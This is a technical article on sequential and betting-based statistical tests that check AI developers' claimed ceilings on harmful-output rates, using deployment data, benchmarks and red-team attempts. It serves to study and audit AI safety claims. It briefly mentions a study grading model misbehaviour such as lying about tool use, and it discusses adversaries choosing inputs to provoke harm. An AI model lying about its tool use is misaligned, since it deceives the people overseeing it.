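# Sequential statistical tests of AI developers' claimed harmful-output rates

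## What a claimed harm rate says, and why repeated checking is a problem

A sequential test is a statistical procedure for checking a claim as data arrive, and it can give a verdict at any point. Abraham Wald set out the classical theory in the 1940s, and medical statisticians later adapted it to clinical trials, where waiting for the last patient's results can lead to more deaths. A newer use is checking AI developers' claims about how often their systems produce harmful output.

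Most of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text, and increasingly carry out tasks, in response to what a user types. The same input can produce different outputs, so a developer can hardly promise that a model will never produce a harmful one, but it can state a rate. The harmful-output rate is the share of a model's outputs that are harmful under a stated rule. The developer claims that this rate is at most p0, the claimed ceiling. As deployment data (records of what the model did for real users) accumulate after release, somebody can check the ceiling against them.

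Suppose a developer claims at most 1 harmful output in 10,000, so p0 = 0.0001, but the true rate, which nobody knows, is 3 in 10,000. On a service that sends a million replies a day, that means about 300 harmful replies a day instead of at most about 100. In the first 10,000 replies, though, the expected counts are only 3 and 1, and chance can easily hide a gap that small.

### The parts of a rate

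The figure of 1 in 10,000 has no definite meaning until the developer specifies the unit, the definition of harm, the grader who applies that definition, the population of inputs, and the period.

Rates per reply, per conversation and per user can differ widely for the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the chatbot's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures count signs of distress in users rather than harmful outputs, but harmful-output rates also depend on the unit counted. If each reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation of twenty replies has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating the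 whole interaction as the unit because each reply depends on what came before and users often rely on the end product of many turns, such as a diagnosis or a series of actions.

The definition of harm is a written rule, and the grader is the person or model that decides whether an output falls under it. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions, so a published rate can change even if the chatbot does not. Graders also disagree with each other. Clinicians who judged whether the model's responses were desirable agreed only 71–77% of the time.

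A harm rate can depend more on the population of inputs than on anything else. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives two rates of disallowed violent content for GPT-5.4. On prompts the company chose because they had caused misbehaviour before, the rate was 16.9%. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic it was 13.7 per 100,000, less than a thousandth of that. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook one for the other would be badly misled.

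As for the period, Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the company's adjustments over time make the comparison less clear. A claim about the rate in March is therefore different from a claim about the rate since release.

The same study is a good example of a fully specified rate. The researchers graded only the final reply in each sampled conversation, described each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, fixed the grading model's instructions in advance, and sampled about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, traffic from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and all users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, so a ceiling tested on this sample applies only to the remaining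 ChatGPT traffic.

For the invented developer, the unit is one reply, the population is all traffic, and the period starts at release and has no end date. We assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes.

### Three claims behind one number

Even then, "at most 1 in 10,000" can mean three different things. Suppose 99% of requests to a chatbot are innocuous and never produce a harmful output, while the other 1% concern weapons and produce one 5 times in 1,000.

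The *every-input claim* is that the probability of harm is at most p0 for every input. This chatbot violates the claim because its probability of harm on a weapons request is 50 times p0.

The *traffic-average claim* is that the rate averaged over a stated population of inputs is at most p0. Here the claim is true. Weapons requests make up 1% of traffic and produce harmful outputs at a rate of 5 in 1,000, so the average is 0.5 in 10,000, half the ceiling. But the claim is true only for that mix of inputs. If weapons requests grow to 4% of traffic, the average rises to 2 in 10,000 and the claim is false for the new population, even though the model hasn't changed.

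The *running-average claim* concerns the outputs that the model has produced so far, in order. Write p_t for the conditional rate, the probability that output number t is harmful given everything seen before it. The claim is that

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t) / t ≤ p0

at every t. Suppose the mix of requests shifts, as above, after 900,000 outputs. The running average then stands at 0.5 in 10,000, and it rises so slowly that the claim stays true for another 450,000 outputs, every one of them from a period in which the rate was twice the ceiling.

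In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Choe and Ramdas call a hypothesis about a running average "weak" and a hypothesis about every single step "strong". They also warn that one test at a chosen date may fail to expose a false weak hypothesis, because an average that is too high one month may be acceptable again by the next.

The every-input claim is the most demanding because it implies the other two. A single prompt that produces harm one time in a hundred would make it false, even though that prompt barely affects the traffic average. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who seeks out difficult cases cannot draw conclusions about average performance. They instead test an intermediate claim, that no sufficiently large subgroup of inputs falls short of a performance threshold. If "sufficiently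 large" meant 1% of traffic, the weapons requests would be just large enough to qualify.

### Who can check, and with what

The claims someone can test depend on what they can see. The developer sees the most, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. It holds the logs, knows when it changed the model, and can often read the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues gave such reasoning to their graders to judge misbehaviour like lying about tool use.

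An outside auditor can send prompts to the model but ordinarily cannot see what other people send, so it cannot measure the traffic average directly. Public collections of conversations are a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour rates from WildChat, a public set of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The invented developer's true rate is three times its ceiling, so a forecast that was too low by a factor of 2.44 would put the rate at only about 1.2 times the ceiling. OpenAI acknowledged in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors do, because production data are private.

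A regulator with the legal power to demand logs can see almost as much as the developer. Otherwise, it must either test the model from outside, as an auditor does, or trust the developer's counts.

### An ordinary test and its fixed plan

An ordinary hypothesis test starts by assuming that the developer's claim, called the *null hypothesis*, is true. The tester takes a sample, counts the harmful outputs, and calculates the probability of a count at least that high if the true rate were exactly at the claimed ceiling. This probability is the *p-value*, and the tester rejects the claim if it falls below a threshold, usually 5%. A *false alarm* is the rejection of a true claim, and α is the highest false-alarm probability the tester will accept. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false claim.

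Suppose the tester draws 10,000 of the invented developer's replies at random. At the claimed ceiling, 3 or more harmful replies would turn up about 8% of the time and 4 or more about 2% of the time, so a 5% test rejects the claim at 4 or more. At the true rate of 3 in 10,000, the count reaches 4 only 35% of the time, so the test misses this threefold breach in about two cases out of three. With 50,000 replies, the test rejects at 10 or more harmful replies, the false-alarm probability is 3.2%, and the power rises to 93%. Passing the smaller test is therefore weak evidence that the developer meets its claim. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, lists reading "not significant" as "no effect" among the standard mistakes.

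This arithmetic assumes a random sample, meaning independent draws that all have the same chance of harm. Deployment does not naturally produce such a sample because, as Xie points out, users adapt to earlier replies, the documents and tools a model uses change, and developers update their models. Sampling at random from stored logs solves the problem for a past period, but not for future traffic.

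The 5% guarantee also assumes a fixed plan. Patra and Jha stress that it applies to the procedure, not to the number, and it holds if the tester chose the sample, the analysis and the time of looking beforehand. AI developers can work this way. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000 or more, and specified a window from 7 to 21 days after release. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is at most 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new types, the total risk of missing one came to 5%. No new type surfaced, but this result covers a single look at one window and depends on their assumption that the audit would catch anything that appeared ten times or more.

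### The cost of looking again

Few people with a live stream of data will look only once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey in which investigators in 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed results while still recruiting or treating patients. Of the 38 trials with responses to a further question, 22 had no rule for when to stop. A company whose dashboard refreshes every morning is far more tempted to check repeatedly. The natural habit is to rerun the test on all the data so far and raise the alarm the first time p drops below 5%.

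The tester acts the first time the count crosses the line, even if it would have fallen back a week later. The chance of a false alarm is therefore the probability of at least one crossing, which grows with the number of looks. Pocock gave the classical figures for a 5% test of two equally good treatments: 8% false alarms with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. He calculated them for normally distributed measurements and evenly spaced looks, and wrote that broadly similar results hold for other data. Patra and Jha simulated a hundred looks and got 37.6%.

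Harm counts are whole numbers, so for rare harms a nominal 5% test usually has a false-alarm rate below 5%, and repeated checking inflates the rate from that lower base. Suppose a developer's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a tester checks after every 10,000 replies, up to 50,000. The chance of at least one false alarm across the five checks is about 6.5%, roughly double the 3.2% for a single test at the end.

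With unlimited looks, a false alarm becomes certain. The gap between the observed count and its expected value, measured in standard errors, fluctuates without any upper limit and eventually crosses any fixed line, but so slowly that a thousand looks produce a false alarm only 53% of the time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Robbins pointed this out in 1952 and that Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. For a claimed ceiling on a harm rate, the certainty applies only if the model's true rate is exactly at the ceiling, so the developer most exposed to false alarms is one that states the lowest ceiling it honestly can. If the true rate is well below the ceiling, the count drifts away from the line as data accumulate and may never cross it.

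Ramdas and Wang note in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that the data alone seldom reveal repeated checking, and that a reader needs to know the tester's protocol for collecting them. A regulator who receives a report of "p = 0.04" cannot tell whether it came from the only look or the fortieth.

Medical researchers traditionally correct for repeated looks by applying a stricter threshold at each one. In 1974 Klim McPherson, a British medical statistician, showed physicians in a two-page note that using a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall false-alarm probability back to 5%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also insisted that researchers write the number and timing of looks into the protocol beforehand. This works for a trial with a fixed end, but a deployed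 chatbot keeps producing replies, and an auditor may want to look early after an incident or continue past the planned end because the evidence is close. The auditor therefore needs a false-alarm probability that covers all possible looks together, however many there are. A test built as a bet against the developer's claim can provide this.

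## How a betting test checks a claimed ceiling

The test tracks an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each reply in turn that the model is more harmful than its developer claims. The odds would be fair if the harm rate were exactly at the claimed ceiling. If the developer is right, the bettor can grow rich only by luck, and the probability of that much luck has a known upper limit, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

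In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) proposed reporting such winnings instead of p-values. In one of his examples, a sceptic starts with $1 and bets each day at a weather forecaster's own probabilities, never risking more than the money accumulated so far. If the sceptic has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, however the sceptic chose the bets. The money can be imaginary, but the sceptic must declare each bet before seeing the outcome.

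### The bettor's wealth

Let Y_t = 1 if output number t is harmful and Y_t = 0 if it is harmless. Before seeing that output, the bettor picks a stake λ_t. The wealth W starts at 1 and changes with each output:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (Y_t − p0))

A harmful output multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ_t(1 − p0), a gain, and a harmless one multiplies it by 1 − λ_t p0, a loss. The stake λ_t must lie between 0 and 1/p0. A negative stake would be a bet that the model is safer than claimed. With a stake above 1/p0, one harmless output would push the wealth below zero, since a stake of exactly 1/p0 already loses all of it. The bettor may choose any stake in this range based on anything known so far, including past outputs, news of a model update or a hunch.

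The developer's protection comes from a one-line calculation. Given everything before it, output t is harmful with probability p_t, the conditional rate, so the expected wealth after the bet is

E[W_t | past] = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (p_t − p0))

If p_t is at most p0, the bracketed term is at most 1, so no stake can make the wealth grow on average. If p_t is above p0, every positive stake has a positive expected return.

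The calculation requires only that the conditional rate never exceed p0. The outputs can be dependent, and the rate can vary. The every-input claim implies this condition, as does the traffic-average claim if the tester draws outputs at random from the stated population. The running-average claim doesn't imply it, so testing that claim requires a different bet.

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2022), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas analysed this wealth formula for any outcome between 0 and 1, so a grader could also score harm by degree. They proved that every fair betting scheme against a stated average has this form, so the tester's only real decision is how much to stake.

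### Why the threshold is 1/α

The known limit on luck is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the claim is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove the bound, suppose the bettor stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after N outputs if it hasn't by then. Stopping is the same as staking 0 from then on, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Because wealth is never negative, the expected final wealth is also at least 1/α times the probability that the wealth reached 1/α. That probability is therefore at most α. This holds for every N, so the bound holds however long the bettor continues.

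The tester therefore rejects the developer's claim when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. That 5% covers the whole test, however many times the tester checks the results. A second auditor can also take over. If the first stops with a wealth of 5 and the second multiplies it by 4 on new data, the combined wealth of 20 is enough to reject the claim.

Wealth is the simplest example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim is true. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* gives another example, the smallest balance among many bettors who play at the same time, each against a different version of the claim. Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes. *Hypothesis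 testing with e-values* presents it as Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 reaches 20 at most 5% of the time) extended from one moment to all moments at once. 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value at every look.

The real false-alarm probability is usually below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap into three parts, which arise because wealth tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing on it, because it shrinks on average when the odds are worse than fair, and because some runs end below the threshold with money left. A tester who commits to a final trial in advance can use part of this gap to lower the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, which tests a rate of 50% against an alternative of 60% over 150 trials, lowering the threshold from 20 to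 about 13.2 raised the power from 64% to 71% and kept the false-alarm probability just under 5%, but that guarantee did not extend past trial 150.

### The stake that reproduces Wald's test

Suppose the bettor suspects a particular harm rate q above p0. A natural stake is

λ = (q − p0) / (p0 (1 − p0))

With this stake, a harmful output multiplies the wealth by q/p0 and a harmless one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p0). Each factor is the probability of the observed output if the rate is q, divided by its probability if the rate is p0. The wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio of q against p0, the statistic in Wald's 1945 sequential test. Conversely, every stake is the right one for some q, which Shafer calls the bet's implied alternative.

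For the invented developer, p0 is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 3 in 10,000. A bettor who guesses q correctly stakes almost exactly 2. Each harmful reply then triples the bettor's wealth, and each harmless one reduces it by about 0.02%, so one harmful reply offsets the losses from roughly 5,500 harmless ones. At the claimed ceiling, a harmful reply comes on average once every 10,000 replies, and the wealth slowly shrinks toward zero. At the true rate, one comes about every 3,300 replies, so the wealth grows.

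The speed of the climb is the *growth rate*, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per output:

q ln(q/p0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p0)) ≈ 0.00013

The wealth has to grow from 1 to 20, so its natural logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that by the average log growth per reply gives about 23,000 replies, about seven of them harmful. The actual average is nearer 26,000 because the last harmful reply usually raises the wealth well past 20. Half of all runs end by about reply 19,000, and three harmful replies are enough to end a run if they all fall within the first 1,500 replies.

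If the developer's true rate were instead exactly 1 in 10,000, this bettor would have about a 3.5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the test had no end date. With this fixed stake, a threshold of 14 would be enough to keep that chance to 5%.

The stake is chosen to maximise the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth because successive bets multiply, so their logarithms add, and over a long run the sum settles near its average. The physicist John Kelly made this argument in 1956. Maximising expected wealth instead would mean staking the full 1/p0 every time. A harmful reply would then multiply the money by 10,000, but a harmless one would lose all of it, which happens on the first reply with probability 99.97%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* adds a 1961 result by Leo Breiman that, for independent outputs with a constant rate, the stake that maximises the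 growth rate also reaches a distant threshold soonest on average.

A tester can also use the growth rate to judge in advance whether a test is worth running. In the example of the invented developer, the bettor can hope to multiply the starting stake by about 3.7 after 10,000 replies. Shafer calls this multiple the implied target. He suggests that a fivefold gain might merit attention and a hundredfold gain might be conclusive, so a test with a target of 3.7 is too short to settle much, even if the suspicion is right.

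### When nobody knows the true rate

A real tester has to guess q, and a bad guess can greatly increase the number of replies the test needs. The table compares a bettor who always knows the true rate with one who assumes it is 3 in 10,000. The figures are the average number of replies each needs to reach a wealth of 20, ignoring the final jump past the threshold.

| True rate per 10,000 | Stake matched to the true rate | Stake set for 3 per 10,000 |
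|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.2 million | may never reject |
| 1.5 | 277,000 | may never reject |
| 2 | 78,000 | 152,000 |
| 3 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 3,300 |

Overbidding is the worse mistake. A bettor who expects 3 in 10,000 loses money in the long run whenever the true rate is below about 1.8 in 10,000, even though any rate above 1 in 10,000 exceeds the ceiling. The first row also shows that a model that exceeds its ceiling by a tenth takes millions of replies to catch, whatever the stake.

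One remedy is to set each stake using an estimate of the harmful-output rate from earlier outputs. This is legitimate because the estimate never uses the output being bet on. However, using the raw proportion of harmful outputs as the estimate can lose the bettor everything. If the first output were harmful, the estimate would be 100%, the matching stake would be 1/p0, and the next harmless output would permanently reduce the bettor's wealth to zero. Testers therefore smooth the estimate or cap the stake. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a cap at half or three quarters of the largest allowed stake, but they intended it for averages of all sizes. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, a stake at half the maximum still loses half the bettor's wealth on one harmless output, so tests for rare harms need a far lower cap.

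The other remedy is a *mixture*. The bettor divides the initial unit among several accounts, each with stakes set for a different q, and adds up the balances. The total is still an e-process, since each account is. With four equal accounts set for 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 in 10,000, the total must reach 20 by the time the best account has multiplied its money by 80. For the invented developer, the test needs at most about 10,700 extra replies on average, but it no longer stalls when the true rate is 1.5 or 2 in 10,000. Finer mixtures spread the money over a continuous range of rates.

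In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) derived a lower limit on the width of any valid interval for an average, which bounds how much another method could improve on betting. Intervals built from well-chosen bets come within a factor of two of this limit, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size and arises because the method has to learn the rate while betting on it.

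### From a test to a range of rates

The bettor can use the same data to bet against every possible rate at once, not only the claimed ceiling, with one game against 1 in 10,000, another against 2 in 10,000, and so on. At any moment, the rates whose games have not yet reached a wealth of 1/α form a set. If the true rate is constant, the wealth in the game against it ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the set contains the true rate at all times with probability at least 1 − α. The series of these sets over time is called a *confidence sequence*.

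Suppose 50,000 replies include 15 harmful ones. A bettor who spreads the money over alternative rates, with exponentially declining weights and a mean rate of 3 in 10,000, can rule out every rate below 1.2 or above 5.9 in 10,000 at the 95% level. The ordinary exact interval, valid only if the tester had fixed the sample size beforehand, runs from 1.7 to 4.9 in 10,000. The bettor's interval, which is part of a confidence sequence, is wider because it remains valid whenever the tester checks the results. Both intervals exclude the claimed ceiling of 1 in 10,000, but the confidence sequence also lets a regulator estimate how far the true rate exceeds that ceiling, which a rejection alone does not.

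### Supporting a claim takes a different bet

As with an ordinary test, failing to refute the claim does not support it. To support the claim, someone must bet against the opposite claim, that the rate is p0 or more.

The boldest such bet stakes all the wealth on the next output being harmless. Each harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p0), and the first harmful one reduces it to zero. For a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the wealth reaches 20 after 29,956 harmless outputs in a row. An ordinary calculation gives the same number, since a model with a harmful-output rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 produces 29,956 harmless outputs in a row 5% of the time. The approximation is called the rule of three: after n trials with no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Because this calculation is also a bet, checking the results repeatedly does not invalidate it as long as the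 outputs remain harmless.

But a developer can easily lose that bet even when its claim is true. A model whose true rate is half the ceiling produces 30,000 clean outputs in a row only 22% of the time. A more cautious bet, sized for a rate of half the ceiling, can survive an occasional harmful output, but it would need about 195,000 outputs on average to support the claim. A developer can therefore get confirmation sooner by stating a ceiling well above the rate it expects.

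Wald's original test could either reject or accept a claim, using a threshold for each that the tester set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, used this design to test whether a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a given limit. When the capability was absent, the test needed up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. They also found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too few trials for the limits their policy claims implied.

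### What a clean benchmark can prove

Evidence before release usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, and a good result usually means that none of them produced harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the 95% upper bound on the harmful-output rate after such a result, for benchmark sizes in common use. The bound is 1 in 174 for 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, and 1 in 701 for 2,100 prompts, the largest set she reviewed, and both are far above 1 in 10,000.

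Kaur also calculates the false-certification probability, her term for the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 100, only 0.5% of runs with 520 prompts come out clean. At 1 in 1,000 the figure is 59%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95%, or 81% with 2,100 prompts. The invented developer, with its true rate of 3 in 10,000, would pass the 520-prompt benchmark 86% of the time.

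Kaur also compares how much a clean result and a single harmful output shift the odds between two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a rate half as high. With 520 prompts, both shift the odds by the same factor when p is about 1.3 in 1,000. When p is lower, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 1 in 10,000, a clean result shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one harmful output nearly doubles them.

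Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harm. At a rate of 1 in 100, the two hypotheses predict about five harms and about two and a half. A single harm is fewer than either predicts, so, as Kaur notes, both results favour the safer hypothesis. The conclusion therefore gives no reason to dismiss a harmful output when the claimed ceiling is low.

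These figures are the best case because they treat the prompts as independent. Benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others too. Kaur estimates that groups of 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 reduce a benchmark to about 29% of its nominal size, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A clean result also doesn't limit the harm rate in real traffic without a further assumption connecting the two. Better reporting would at least let readers do the arithmetic themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials.

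### Harms too rare to count

All these sample sizes grow in proportion to 1/p0. Supporting a ceiling of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean outputs, and exposing a rate three times as high takes about 2.3 million outputs. A service that sends a million replies a day produces that many within three days, so the bottleneck is grading. A tester who can grade only 100,000 outputs cannot support a ceiling below about 3 in 100,000, even if every output is clean. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum for a benchmark. With that many trials, a clean result shifts the odds from a rate p toward half that rate by a factor of two or more only if p is at least 1.4 in 100,000.

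A claim of a very low rate is much easier to refute than to support. Suppose a developer claims at most 1 harmful output in a billion and one turns up among the first million. If the claim were true, the chance of that would be at most 1 in 1,000. Someone who had bet on a rate of 1 in a million would now hold at least 368 times the original stake. Supporting the same claim takes about 3 billion clean outputs, or more than eight years of that service's traffic with a grader reading all of it. For a catastrophe that might happen once in the lifetime of a product, counting outputs can refute the claim only after the catastrophe has happened, and can practically never support it.

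Kaur's way round this is to use skilled attempts to provoke the harm. If a team of testers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed attempt gives as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and the whole attempt counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. A developer would have to measure the testers' success rate against an unsafe model by using a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur reports that almost no developers publish this rate.

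### Why Hoeffding's inequality is a poor fit

Some proposals for certifying AI systems use an older tool, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded observations is likely to stray from its true value, whatever their distribution. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that developers use statistical tools to show they meet it, with the error margin calculated from Hoeffding's inequality. Their example uses an aviation threshold of 1 in a billion, at 99% confidence.

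Fixing the threshold publicly and in advance is sensible, but this inequality requires an impossibly large number of trials. Showing that a rate is below p0 after observing no failures takes ln(1/α)/(2 p0²) trials, whereas the exact calculation takes roughly ln(1/α)/p0. At that threshold, the inequality requires 2.3 billion billion trials instead of 4.6 billion. For a less strict ceiling of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it requires 150 million instead of 30,000.

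As Shekhar and Ramdas explain, Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest variance that observations between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, the variance is only about 1/10,000, so the inequality allows for far more noise than there is. A betting test avoids this because its payoffs depend on p0 itself.

The same problem affects sequential tests. Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, showed that for some data streams whose true average exceeds the claimed one by m, a Hoeffding-based test needs at least a number of observations proportional to 1/m² to reject the claim. The corresponding minimum for a test with this section's wealth formula is proportional only to 1/m. For the invented developer, the best Hoeffding-based bet would need about 37 million replies to do what the likelihood-ratio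 bet does in 23,000.

### Does a fixed-size test need fewer data?

An auditor who will look only once, at a well-chosen sample size, needs less data with the exact fixed-size test described earlier than with the betting test. The table gives the probability of showing that the invented developer's rate of 3 in 10,000 exceeds the claimed ceiling. In each fixed-size test, the auditor looks once, at the final reply, while the bettor may win at any point up to then.

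| Replies | Fixed-size exact test | Bettor staking for 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35% | 23% |
| 26,000 | 79% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 88% |

The bettor, however, needs only 26,000 replies on average and will eventually reject the claimed ceiling if the true rate doesn't change. A tester who fixes the sample at 26,000 replies misses the excess about one time in five and then has no valid way to continue the test. Choosing a sample size also means guessing the true rate, q. If q is 2 in 10,000, a test of 26,000 replies detects the excess only 42% of the time.

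Shafer points out that an ordinary fixed-size test is itself a bet, an all-or-nothing one that pays 1/α if the result falls in the rejection region. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) describes a result by Koning and Van Meer that turns this into a running test. As data arrive, the tester recalculates the probability that the fixed-size test will end in rejection, given the data so far and assuming a rate of exactly p0. That probability, divided by its starting value, behaves like a bettor's wealth. The tester can monitor it continuously without losing any of the fixed-size test's power.

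In the test with 50,000 replies, which rejects at ten harms, this means stopping as soon as the tenth harm appears. At the true rate, that takes about 33,000 replies on average. The tester cannot usefully continue the test past 50,000 replies, because a bet of this kind is worth nothing if only nine harms have appeared by then.

A known deadline, such as a regulator's reporting date, is therefore worth building into the bet. Taga and colleagues show that a bettor who is behind schedule can do better by staking more than the growth-maximising amount, and one who is ahead by staking less. They trained a program to choose stakes this way, and it rejected false claims within the deadline more often than earlier betting methods did. The open-ended bet remains the natural choice for a chatbot with no planned end of service, although in the example it loses 5 percentage points of power at 50,000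 replies.

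## When someone chooses the inputs

The betting test protects an honest developer as long as the conditional rate never exceeds the claimed ceiling. Who supplies the inputs can affect whether it does. Attackers look for inputs that produce harmful outputs, auditors send difficult prompts to save time, and a developer under inspection would prefer easy ones.

### An attacker cannot force a false alarm

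Suppose the developer makes the every-input claim, that the probability of harm is at most p0 whatever the input. An attacker who wants to discredit the developer reads every past output, watches the bettor's wealth, and picks the next input x_t by any method at all. Write h(x) for the probability that the model produces a harmful output on input x, where x includes the whole conversation so far. The model generates its output with fresh randomness, so

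P(Y_t = 1 | past, x_t) = h(x_t) ≤ p0

The inequality holds for every input the attacker could have picked, so it also holds on average over the attacker's choice, which means the conditional rate p_t is at most p0. No stake can then make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality requires no further condition, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. If the claim is true, the attacker's skill makes no difference because there is no input with a rate above p0 to find. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues rely on this property to let auditors sample in any way they like.

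The bettor may also look at the input before choosing the stake. A bettor who stakes nothing on recipe requests and a lot on a prompt that produced harm yesterday still loses money on average if the claim is true, but exposes a false claim much sooner.

The proof requires the tester to count every output. An attacker who generates 10,000 replies and submits only a harmful one has chosen the output rather than the input. A model exactly at a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one harmful reply in such a batch 63% of the time. The proof also depends on the fresh randomness in each output. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, h(x) is either 0 or 1. The every-input claim then means that no input produces harm, so a single harmful output refutes it.

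Nobody can therefore make a true claim look false by choosing the inputs, but anyone who controls them can keep a false claim from being exposed by sending only requests that never produce harm. Exposing a false claim takes capable attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that real adversaries keep seeking new attacks and tailor them to particular targets, and it regards competitions among human attackers as a key way to test how well models resist attack. If the organisers log every attempt, the results can be used directly in a betting test of the every-input claim.

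### An average claim has no such protection

Suppose the developer makes the traffic-average claim instead. Risky requests make up 1% of its traffic and produce harm 1% of the time, and the other 99% of requests never produce harm. The average harm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the claim is true.

If an auditor sends only risky requests, the conditional rate is 1 in 100 at every step, a hundred times the ceiling. A bettor who bets on a rate of 3 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, triples their wealth with each harmful output and passes 20 at the third, which comes after about 300 prompts on average. The test would almost always reject the claim, even though it is true.

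The auditor has correctly refuted the every-input claim. The only mistake is reporting this as a refutation of the claimed average. An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the risky requests produced harm half the time, the average would be 50 in 10,000, but an auditor who sent only other requests would never see a harmful output. In both cases the auditor has replaced the mix of inputs that the claim refers to. Natural changes in traffic can also replace that mix.

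### Drawing prompts with known probabilities

An auditor can concentrate on risky requests and still test the average by drawing prompts at random with known probabilities and reweighting the results. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the target population, which defines the average, from the sampling policy, which determines where the auditor looks. Divide the traffic into slices. Slice j makes up a share s_j of traffic and produces harm at rate h_j, and the auditor draws from it with probability r_j. When prompt t comes from slice j, the reweighted outcome is

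Z_t = (s_j / r_j) × Y_t

and its expected value is

Σ r_j × (s_j / r_j) × h_j = Σ s_j h_j

which is the traffic average, because the sampling probabilities cancel. The auditor then bets on Z_t in place of Y_t. The probabilities can change in light of earlier results, as long as the auditor fixes them before each draw.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) adapted betting to reweighted data of this kind. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied the approach to audits of deployed models, testing whether a model treats groups of people alike. Their method can use data gathered for another purpose.

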